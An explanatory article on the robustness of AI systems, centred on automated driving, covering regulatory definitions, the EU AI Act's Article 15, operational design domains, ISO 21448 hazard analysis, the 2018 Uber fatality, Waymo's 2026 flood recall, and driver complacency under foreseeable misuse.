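# Robustness of AI systems in normal use, foreseeable misuse and unexpected conditions

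## What robustness means

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep an acceptable level of performance across a stated range of conditions. Engineers applied the word to control systems and software long before AI, but it matters especially for AI because most modern AI systems learn their behaviour from examples. A trained model picks up statistical patterns in its training data, and those patterns are not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that performance tends to fall quickly outside experimental conditions, and that machines in the physical world normally depart somewhat from their training conditions because sensors pick up noise, production tolerances vary and technicians recalibrate parts. Self-driving cars are a good example because they meet many combinations of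 weather, roadworks and other people, and there are public records of their failures.

Under Principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". A driverless taxi is in normal use when it carries a passenger across town on a dry afternoon and gives way to someone on a crossing. An example of foreseeable misuse is a driver answering messages while the car steers itself on the motorway, when the driver is supposed to keep watching. The maker never intended this, but it was predictable from how people drive. Adverse conditions might be a storm that cuts the power, so that the taxi reaches a large junction where every traffic light is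 dark.

"Appropriately" is a weaker requirement than "as well as before", so the taxi could slow to a crawl at the dark junction, or pull over and wait, and still meet the principle. The OECD also wants people to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that misbehaves. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD's explanatory page, refers to existing law, such as consumer protection, to explain which risks are "unreasonable", and leaves governments to work out how far that law applies to AI. The principle contains no numbers, and "other adverse conditions" could cover almost anything.

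### Naming the range

Some technical definitions of robustness are tighter than others. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international vocabulary standard for AI, defines it as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from the same year, uses nearly the same wording but ends with "a variety of circumstances". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the TS 5723 wording in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and added a second aim, that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that minimize harm to people. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act doesn't define robustness but requires providers to make certain systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within the system and in its operating environment.

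Of the four texts, only ISO/IEC 22989 uses the phrase "any circumstances", and taken literally, no system meets it. For example, a car's performance will drop if ice covers its cameras. "A variety of circumstances" is too weak, because drizzle and sunshine already count as a variety. The AI Act comes closer to giving a range by referring to the environment in which the system operates. Its Article 13 also requires providers to describe, in the instructions for use, the known and foreseeable circumstances that could lower performance, but the provider still has to fill in the details. None of the four texts gives an actual range, which is understandable in a general document, but it means nobody can check a product against a definition alone.

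Suppose two makers both call their cars robust. One has tested in Phoenix, the other in Oslo in January. Both may be sincere, and a buyer has learned almost nothing from the word. Nor can anyone refute either claim: if the Phoenix car slides off a snowy road, its maker can reply that snow was never part of the promise. The claim gets content once the maker writes down the conditions it covers, because a tester can then go looking for a listed condition in which the car fails. (For driving systems this written range is the operational design domain.)

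The phrase "maintain its level of performance" hides another gap. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians in every kind of weather maintains its level perfectly. So a usable definition needs a minimum standard as well as a range, and a little notation makes both explicit. Let C be the stated set of conditions, for example every combination of light, weather and road type on the maker's list. For each condition c in C, let R(c) be the average loss, a number for how badly the system does in situations of that kind. Let τ be the largest loss that anyone is willing to accept. The system is robust over C, at level τ, if

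R(c) ≤ τ for every c in C.

A system is robust over a set of conditions only if it meets the limit in every one of them, including the rare ones. For example, a hypothetical pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 1,000 by day, 2 in 1,000 on dry nights and 50 in 1,000 on wet nights, and the limit is 10 in 1,000. If 78% of encounters happen by day, 20% on dry nights and 2% on wet nights, the overall miss rate is about 2.2 in 1,000, well within the limit. The detector still isn't robust over all three conditions, because on wet nights it misses five times as many people as the limit allows. The overall rate hides this failure because wet nights are rare.

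Adding conditions to C can only make the claim harder to satisfy. The maker in the example could make its claim true by removing wet nights from C, which is legitimate as long as the car then stays off the road on wet nights.

Machine-learning researchers often subtract a model's accuracy on altered or shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary test data, and treat a small difference as a sign of robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) describe this practice in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and warn that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. A detector that is equally inaccurate on both kinds of data also looks robust by this measure. Setting a fixed limit on the loss avoids that problem, but someone must still choose how to measure loss, and a poor choice will give misleading results under either method.

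NIST's second aim requires a second inequality, because people still want a limit on harm outside C, where the maker promises no particular performance. Let C⁺ be a wider set that includes conditions the system was never meant to handle, let H(c) be the expected harm in condition c, and let η be the most harm anyone will accept. The requirement is that H(c) ≤ η for every c in C⁺. A taxi, for example, doesn't have to know how to cross a flooded street as long as it avoids driving into one. C⁺ is much harder to write down than C because it has to include conditions nobody thought of, so in practice engineers approximate it with general protections such as a safe stop.

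### Accuracy, reliability, security and safety

These four words often turn up next to robustness, and a system can have any of them without it.

Accuracy is how close a system's answers are to the right ones, usually on a particular set of test data. A sign reader that scores 99% on photographs from sunny streets and 70% on photographs taken in snow is accurate on the sunny set, but robust to the change in weather only by a very low standard. A crude parking sensor that gives distances to the nearest half metre in fog, darkness and rain alike is robust for its modest job but not very accurate.

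ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The conditions stay fixed over that time. A car's computer might run for 10,000 hours without a crash while its software misreads every temporary road layout, in which case the hardware is reliable but the system is fragile. Software that handles every road layout in the country could also run on an unreliable computer that restarts itself once a week.

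Security deals with deliberate attacks. A car's software can recognise faded, dirty and half-hidden stop signs and still fail to read one with a sticker that an attacker designed to make it unreadable. An attacker can also steal the software without changing how the car drives. Sources differ on whether robustness includes resistance to attacks. The OECD counts digital security risks among the adverse conditions that a robust system withstands, and machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to doctored inputs. The AI Act classes such attacks under cybersecurity.

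Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not the system does its task. A shuttle that parks whenever it rains is safe in the rain but not robust, because it stops carrying passengers. A cruise control that stays within 1 km/h of the driver's chosen 110 km/h in sunshine, darkness and thick fog does its task robustly, but it is unsafe in the fog because it keeps the car at that speed.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

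Article 15 of the AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Roughly, these are AI systems that are products, or safety parts of products, regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing. Providers must give these systems an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep their performance consistent throughout their lifecycle. In its impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues quote, the European Commission acknowledges that any business already wants its product to work, but says the rule exists to make substandard operators improve.

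The Act's robustness paragraph first requires providers to take technical and organisational measures against errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It suggests redundancy as one method, including backup and fail-safe plans. In a car, this could be a second braking circuit or a spare computer that can stop the vehicle.

Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Such a feedback loop could arise if a taxi fleet's routing software avoided an awkward junction. The fleet would gather few examples from that junction, so the next version of the software would learn little about it and be even more likely to avoid it. The provision mentions only systems that keep learning, but Nolte and colleagues argue that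 a frozen model can also change its surroundings, and that the general duty of consistent performance may require its provider to address this effect.

The AI Act deals with attacks in a separate paragraph, which covers tampering with training data or ready-made model components, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, attempts to extract confidential information, and "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. Intention separates this paragraph from the one on robustness, so a stop sign faded by the sun is a robustness matter and one altered by a vandal is a cybersecurity matter, even if the camera receives much the same picture. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers accidents as well as attacks. Nolte and colleagues expect this mismatch to cause problems, because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity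 requirements.

Their larger complaint is that the requirements are vague. The general duty is to achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness, while the specific one is to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds much stricter. Read literally, the second phrase sets no limit, since an engineer can always add another sensor. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by reading "appropriate" robustness as "as resilient as possible", then softening that standard with other articles of the Act, which refer to the system's purpose and the state of the art and accept some remaining risk. This reading is sensible and probably the only workable one, but it leaves the central judgement to the provider's own risk assessment.

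The term "consistent" performance is just as vague. Researchers could measure it as the variance of a score over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and the Act doesn't specify how much is too much. It doesn't define "lifecycle" either, which may or may not mean the same as the "lifetime" used elsewhere in the text.

The EU usually resolves this kind of vagueness with a harmonised standard, a technical document that translates a legal duty into specific requirements. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities would have to prove that it doesn't comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness as one of ten areas for which the Commission has requested standards. CEN and CENELEC, two federations of national standards bodies, were due to finish the standards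 by August 2025, but told Euronews (2025) that spring that the work would run into 2026.

Work on a robustness standard has gone worse than work in some of the other areas. In February 2026, a combined draft on accuracy and robustness was about to go to the Commission for review before public comment, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July, the combined draft was no longer listed in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, and its number in the series was assigned to transparency. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, Germany's standards body, lists robustness as a separate project with a start date of 4 August 2026, and DIN has another project for accuracy with the same date. The drafters will presumably reuse text from the earlier version, so the delay may be shorter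 than the new date suggests, but providers still have no finished robustness standard to follow.

Other parts of the programme are further along. The quality management standard, which covers how a company organises its work, failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but gained harmonised status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. It states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that following it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

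CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the drafting of standards by cutting stages from the process and giving the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on administration, called for more openness about how the drafting bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). These complaints carry some weight, because a harmonised standard on robustness will in practice determine what "appropriate" means.

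The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the deadlines, citing late standards as one reason. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Its vague phrases all remain. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that they mainly give Brussels more time. On robustness that seems fair, because companies now know when they must comply with Article 15 but have little more idea than before of what compliance will involve.

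The duty reaches cars only indirectly. Cars in the EU need type approval, an official check of a vehicle model before sale, under separate vehicle regulations. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lists those regulations in Section B of Annex I, and its Article 2(2) exempts AI in Section B products from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Commission must still take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The Omnibus amends the aviation and machinery regulations alongside the AI Act, but not the two main vehicle regulations, so this obligation remains in vehicle law. Article 15 therefore applies to carmakers only in whatever form the approval rules give it, and the dates in 2027 and 2028 are not deadlines for their driving software.

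The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience or user assistance are excluded. A carmaker could argue that lane centring is a convenience, but regulators would have good reason to disagree, because a failure can cause a crash.

### Levels of driving automation and the parts of a driving system

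J3016, the standard scale of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International, has six levels. Its main distinction is also between features that assist a driver and features that replace one.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
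| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task under stated conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task under stated conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever and whenever a human could drive | Nothing |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car has a driver-assistance system, and a human is responsible for noticing its mistakes. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, and nobody needs to watch the road while that system is working. Waymo's driverless taxis are at Level 4.

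A level describes how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. A Level 2 system could drive for months without an error and still be Level 2, because its maker relies on a person to catch the next one. A robustness claim at Level 2 therefore has to include the driver's attention as one of the conditions that vary, and attention tends to get worse as the system gets better. A Level 4 claim can't rely on a human, but it can exclude difficult conditions if the car is kept out of them. Level 5 comes closest to the "any circumstances" of ISO/IEC 22989, although the standard that defines the levels accepts that a flood or whiteout that would stop a competent human driver may stop the car too.

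An automated driving system traditionally works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) first collect raw signals. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds, while other software works out where the car is on its map. Prediction software then estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning software uses these estimates to set the car's path and speed, and a controller converts that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second.

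A self-driving car can have four separate reasons to fail in a single street scene, each needing a different remedy. For example, a cyclist on a cargo bike may be coming up behind a parked van in heavy rain. Water on a lens may blur the image, which is a sensing problem. The large box on the front of the bike may lead the perception software to label the bike and rider as a small vehicle. If the van's door opens, the cyclist will swerve, but a prediction model trained mostly on cyclists riding straight will predict that this one keeps going straight. Oncoming traffic may leave the planner with no comfortable option.

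Errors also pass from one part to the next. A prediction model trained on clean, steady tracks may make errors on the jittery ones that perception produces in the rain, even though neither part has broken down. This matters when testing robustness, because research papers mostly study single models, while the AI Act regulates whole systems. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as calling for a separate assessment of each component, followed by a combined result for the system. But a driving system can fail even when every part passes its own test, so combining component scores can miss failures. Some developers, including Tesla and Wayve, now train one large network to handle most of the steps from camera images to a driving path. This removes many of the handovers between parts, along with many of the points where an engineer could check which part went wrong.

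## Stating the conditions the system must handle

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system sets out the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system may operate. Engineers need it to choose sensors, testers to choose tests, and operators to decide whether to send the cars out on a stormy evening.

### How to write an operational design domain

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published ISO 34503, a guide to writing these documents. It applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, since a Level 5 system has no limits to write down. The guide sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, such as lanes, signs, junctions, the road surface and temporary roadworks. Traffic lights count as scenery even though they change. Environmental conditions include temperature,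 wind, rain, snow, airborne particles and light. They also include the data connection, which a car may need for remote help. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself.

Each attribute then gets a limit. A writer can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another, such as wet roads at speeds below 50 mph. The limits should be objective, such as "up to 10 mm of rain per hour" rather than "light rain", because people can disagree about what counts as light. Buyers can write these documents as well as makers. For example, a city council that wants a driverless shuttle can put a domain in its contract and ask bidders to meet it.

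ISO 34503 has a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where the cars will operate. If a car designed for up to 10 mm of rain per hour goes into service in a city where storms bring 50 mm, the maker has to decide what the car does in a storm. The guide states that no practical definition will cover everything that can happen in the target domain, so the car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its design domain. The guide does not cover how the car should detect that it has left, which requires separate methods.

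### A freeway robotaxi service

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis on freeways. A much shortened version of its domain might look like this, with invented limits.

| Attribute | Limit | When the company can know |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Freeways on the company's own map | Before the trip |
| Speed | Posted limit of 65 mph or less | Before the trip |
| Light | Day or night | Before the trip |
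| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour | Roughly before the trip, from radar and gauges |
| Lane closures | Any, planned or not | Planned ones before the trip, others on the road |
| Other road users | All vehicles, and people on foot after a breakdown | On the road |

The domain also needs a rule for leaving it safely, because a car can't just stop in the middle lane of a freeway. A workable rule for rain might be that the car takes the next exit once its own sensors measure more than 10 mm per hour, and doesn't return until the rain has stayed below 7 mm per hour for ten minutes. Without the gap between those two thresholds, the car could leave and rejoin the freeway with every passing shower.

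The limit has to be lower than the heaviest rain the car can handle, because leaving takes time. Let K be the heaviest rain in which the car still drives acceptably, g the fastest rate at which rain gets heavier, and t the longest time the car needs to reach an exit. The limit L should then satisfy

L ≤ K − g × t.

If K is 15 mm per hour, g is 1 mm per hour each minute and t is 3 minutes, the limit can be at most 12 mm per hour, so a limit of 10 leaves some room. In a cloudburst, g might be 5, which would reduce the highest safe limit to zero. The company would then have to keep its cars off the freeway whenever a cloudburst was possible.

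An unannounced lane closure is worse, because there is no build-up to measure. If a lorry sheds its load and a crew puts out cones, the first sign of the closure may be the cones themselves, 200 metres ahead. At 65 mph the car covers that distance in about seven seconds. The table includes unannounced closures because the company can't keep the car away from them by excluding them from its domain, so the car has to be able to handle them. Cars can also fail to respond to planned works. In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into scheduled works in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

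An exclusion works only for conditions the car can avoid. Snow usually qualifies, because forecasts give hours of warning and the cars can stay in the depot, but a person climbing out of a broken-down vehicle doesn't, because the car gets no such warning.

### Hazards without a fault

A car can be dangerous even when every part of it works. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug, on the assumption that the car is safe if everything behaves as its designers intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise without such faults, a subject engineers call "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

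ISO 21448 traces these hazards to two kinds of weakness. The specification may have a gap, so that the car has no correct response to some situation. A draft of the standard (ISO, 2021) gave uncommon road signs as an example. Or the technology may not be good enough to meet a sound specification, as when spray blocks a camera's view. Either weakness can go unnoticed for years until a "triggering condition", such as the uncommon sign or the spray, causes dangerous behaviour. Foreseeable misuse can also be a triggering condition.

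The standard places every relevant scenario in one of four areas, depending on whether the developers know about it and whether it makes the car behave dangerously.

| Area | Status | Example for the freeway taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Steady light rain, which the car has handled in tests |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Cones hidden behind a lorry at night, to which the car reacts late |
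| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A lorry carrying working traffic lights, before anyone has thought of it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An untested boat on a trailer, which the car would correctly treat as a large vehicle |

A scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when somebody discovers it through analysis, simulation, a test drive or a crash. Discovery alone doesn't make the car safer. The scenario reaches area 1 only after engineers have changed the software, improved a sensor or restricted where the car goes, and checked that the change worked. Tests also move harmless scenarios from area 4 to area 1, which removes no risk but gives the developers evidence.

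Scenarios can also move the other way, because a software update may spoil behaviour that used to be fine, or a new traffic law may make it wrong. This is one reason why the standard requires developers to set up, before release, a process for monitoring cars in the field, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, a paper from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024).

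The size of an area is a count of scenarios, not a measure of danger. A developer who fixes a thousand freak events may achieve less than one who fixes a common problem at motorway exits. The risk from a set of hazardous scenarios is roughly

risk = sum over scenarios of (how often it occurs × chance that it causes harm × severity of the harm).

It is hard to estimate how often a scenario occurs, because conditions tend to occur together. Suppose heavy rain blurs a car's cameras in 1% of driving hours, and deep water lies on the route in 0.1% of hours. If the two were independent, the car would meet both in 1 hour in 100,000. But if all the deep water comes from heavy rain, it meets both in 1 hour in 1,000, a hundred times as often. ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this dependence, and Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that only data from customers' cars can show how strong it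 is.

The research review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for working out how large the hazardous set is. The standard is also vague about how to turn a target for the whole car into targets for its parts, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). For instance, a company might set a maximum rate of serious crashes for the car and still not know how many pedestrians its detector can be allowed to miss.

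### How hazard analysis feeds the list

Hazard analysis is an organised search for ways the system could cause harm. It usually starts from the harm and works backwards to possible causes. For the freeway taxi, one harmful event would be driving at speed into a closed lane. The engineers ask which part of the system could let that happen. A lorry might hide the cones from the cameras, the perception software might misclassify them as litter, or the planner might steer between them to avoid a braking car. The engineers then ask what would trigger each failure, how likely the trigger is and how bad the result would be.

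Each answer leads to a change in either the design or the stated conditions. If the perception software misses cones at night, the company can train it on more night-time images or restrict the service to daylight until it has done so. ISO 21448 lists both system modifications and functional restrictions as safety measures, and its process feeds the results back into the specification. The domain is therefore often narrower after the analysis.

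Sometimes the search also turns up an attribute that nobody had listed, which makes the list longer. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of search methods, attributes an unknown dangerous scenario either to a factor nobody has considered or to a new combination of familiar factors. Computers are good at searching combinations, though the numbers grow quickly. Twenty factors that are each present or absent, such as glare, rain or a vehicle cutting in, make 190 possible pairs but more than a million combinations overall. Recombining the listed factors can't produce one that is missing, so developers depend on expert knowledge, accident records and road experience to find it.

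*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests checking first whether the domain is valid and complete, and then whether the hazard analysis within it is sound. Checking the domain separately is useful because a thorough analysis of the wrong domain can look convincing.

### The 2018 Uber death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

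Uber had limited its tests in the area to mapped, non-highway routes at speeds of up to 45 mph. It ruled out heavy rain and snow but allowed driving at night. The crash happened within all of these limits. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the car had approached at about 45 mph on its usual test loop. The system recorded no sensor or software failure during the trip.

The gap was in how the software predicted people's movements. It gave most objects a goal based on their type. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software could still use their movement to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle, then changed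 the label several times. Each change erased the record of her movement. Whenever the software classified an object as "other", it treated the object as stationary.

At that speed, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. It could have stopped in a little over 40 metres while braking within the limits Uber had set for its software. The system was slow to recognise the danger. Its designers had also suppressed emergency braking for one second to avoid false alarms, relying on the human operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

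According to an NTSB document that predates the final report and was quoted by Fortune (2019), Uber's "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report qualifies this, because the software could sometimes predict a crossing away from a crosswalk. It also gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The gap in the design wasn't the only failure, but an attentive operator would have compensated for it without fixing it.

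Uber's software had a category for pedestrians but did not account for them crossing roads between junctions, so a longer list of road users would not have helped. ISO 34503 leaves behaviour to test scenarios, which combine a set of conditions with what each road user does in them. Developers therefore need a list of scenarios as well as a domain. People cross between junctions every day, and a competent hazard analysis would have found this scenario.

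### The 2026 flood recall

Waymo's flood recall involved a hazard that the car had detected. A recall is the formal US procedure for correcting a safety defect, and for software it can mean an update or a limit on where the vehicle runs. Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The water swept it into a creek, as The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* reported, but nobody was hurt.

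The filing doesn't give a cause, so it isn't clear why the software slowed the car without stopping it. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the same city, San Antonio, earlier in April. In ISO 21448's terms, deep water was already a known hazard, and the company had to either change how the car responded to it or keep the car away from it.

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation" for all 3,791 vehicles. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. This was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still working on a final one when it filed in May.

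Narrowing the stated conditions is much faster than changing how the system behaves. Waymo changed its whole fleet in a day, while a new response to water would have needed design work and testing. New driving behaviour can also introduce faults, such as sudden stops for harmless puddles, and keeping cars in the depot avoids that risk. In the notation used earlier, Waymo removed conditions from C, and its cars then had to stay out of them.

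On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush, and several Waymo cars got stuck. One was carrying a videographer from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. According to AJC (2026), that car stalled in water three times and once drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo said that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory, and that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It didn't answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a burst water main.

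Waymo's limits are based on weather and location, which are only proxies for the hazard of deep water on the road. A storm warning will keep cars off many roads that stay dry, and a burst main can flood a street on a sunny day. The new limits, an interim remedy, failed to keep the cars out of the water. The Next Web called the remedy a software patch that didn't work, which is less accurate because the filing describes no change to what a car does when it reaches water.

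Narrowing the operating conditions mostly burdens passengers. Waymo had suspended service in five cities by 21 May, and service in Atlanta stayed off for a week (AJC, 2026). People still have to get home in a storm, and some will ride with a human driver through the same water. The stranded videographer finished her journey in an Uber. Each exclusion also creates another boundary that a car may cross mid-trip, and a fleet that stays in during storms collects little data on how to drive in them. Regulators can also impose limits. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars repeatedly entered construction zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

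Narrowing the conditions was still a sensible first response, because the alternative was to leave a known hazard in place while engineers worked on it. But it is a poor permanent solution for a taxi service in cities where heavy rain is common.

### Can anyone list an open world?

The main objection to listing conditions in advance is that public roads are open-ended, so no list will ever be complete. Koopman and Widen (2024) make this argument in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. ISO 21448 allows for gaps in a specification and expects developers to find them by repeated testing, but it still presumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before release. Koopman and Widen doubt that this holds without a human driver to handle the rest. In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that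 datasets are inherently incomplete, partly because there is no end to the rare situations that can occur and partly because the world keeps changing.

The objection is right that no list can be complete, as ISO 34503 acknowledges. But the Uber death and the San Antonio flood are not good evidence of this, because pedestrians crossing roads and rain flooding them belong on any first draft of the list. Much of a list's practical value comes from catching ordinary things that a team has overlooked.

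Developers can also estimate how often new kinds of event will occur without knowing what those events will be. In a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about n₁/N, where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a fleet has logged 2,000 unusual events, and 60 kinds of event appear only once, about 3% of the next unusual events should be of a kind the fleet has not recorded. The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so it is of little use when the fleet moves to a new city. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new events will be.

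How the system handles unlisted things therefore matters a good deal. Uber's software treated any object it couldn't identify as stationary, so the car carried on as if the road were clear. A more cautious design would slow the car for anything unfamiliar near its path, though it would sometimes brake needlessly.

Koopman and Widen want to keep the operational design domain and make enforcing it part of the definition of safety. A pilot decides whether the weather is fit for flying, but a driverless car has nobody on board to make that kind of decision, so the system has to refuse trips outside its domain. It must also respond acceptably when an unforeseen event has "forcibly ejected" it from the domain at short notice. Waymo's interim limits dealt with refusing trips, but the cars in Atlanta were already on the road when the water rose, so they needed to respond acceptably outside the domain.

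## Designing for foreseeable misuse

A driverless car must detect when it has reached its limits, but a driver-assistance system leaves much of this to the driver. People are bad at monitoring a system that rarely requires them to intervene. Even Uber's paid operator was looking at her phone before the crash in Tempe, and ordinary owners have less training and nobody checking on them.

Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition depends on what the provider could predict, so a provider can't exclude a behaviour by forbidding it in the manual. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of such misuse along with those of intended use. Like Article 15, Article 9 applies to cars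 only through vehicle law.

ISO 21448 classifies misuse as direct or indirect, depending on its effect. Direct misuse triggers dangerous behaviour by the car, as when a driver switches on a motorway steering feature on a winding lane. Indirect misuse doesn't change the car's behaviour but removes a protection. For example, a driver who is reading can't correct the car if it drifts towards a barrier. According to the standard, overconfidence in a system can cause misuse. The standard excludes deliberate alterations to the vehicle.

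### Misuse, error and attack

Someone who makes an error is trying to use the system properly. In Tesla's cars, turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, and some drivers apparently did this without noticing. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which this happened, 43 of them less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. The remedy for such errors is a clearer display or a simpler control.

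A driver who misuses the system, for example by answering messages while the car steers, knows the rule but breaks it for convenience, expecting the car to cope. An attacker wants the system to fail or to do something its owner wouldn't allow. Better displays won't stop an attacker, and they may not stop the driver either.

Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a driver's hand is harder to classify. The act is deliberate and defeats a safeguard, but the driver doesn't want to crash. The cybersecurity paragraph in Article 15 of the AI Act covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties", a term that doesn't fit an owner tampering with their own car. The weight looks like misuse under Article 3(13), and a maker could hardly call it unforeseeable, since companies have sold devices for this purpose and NHTSA told one of them to stop in 2018.

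### Why people stop watching

Watching for something rare is tiring, and people quickly get worse at it. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

People are worse at catching an automatic system's failures when its reliability is constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept changing. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of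 them, so the monitoring itself wasn't too hard. Those with all three tasks had moved their attention to the ones that seemed to need it.

Something similar happens in real cars. Morando and colleagues (2021) studied where drivers looked before and after the 290 times they switched off Tesla's Autopilot. With Autopilot on, 22% of glances down or towards the centre screen lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving. The drivers chose when to use Autopilot, probably on easier stretches, so Autopilot may not explain the whole difference.

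Drivers also form beliefs about what the car can do, mostly from trips on which nothing went wrong. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of failure on the next trip after n trips without one is 1/(n + 2), or about 8% after 10 trips and 0.2% after 500. The driver's growing trust is reasonable as long as the next trip resembles the earlier ones, but not when the driver extends it to something the car has never faced, such as a fire engine parked across the lane.

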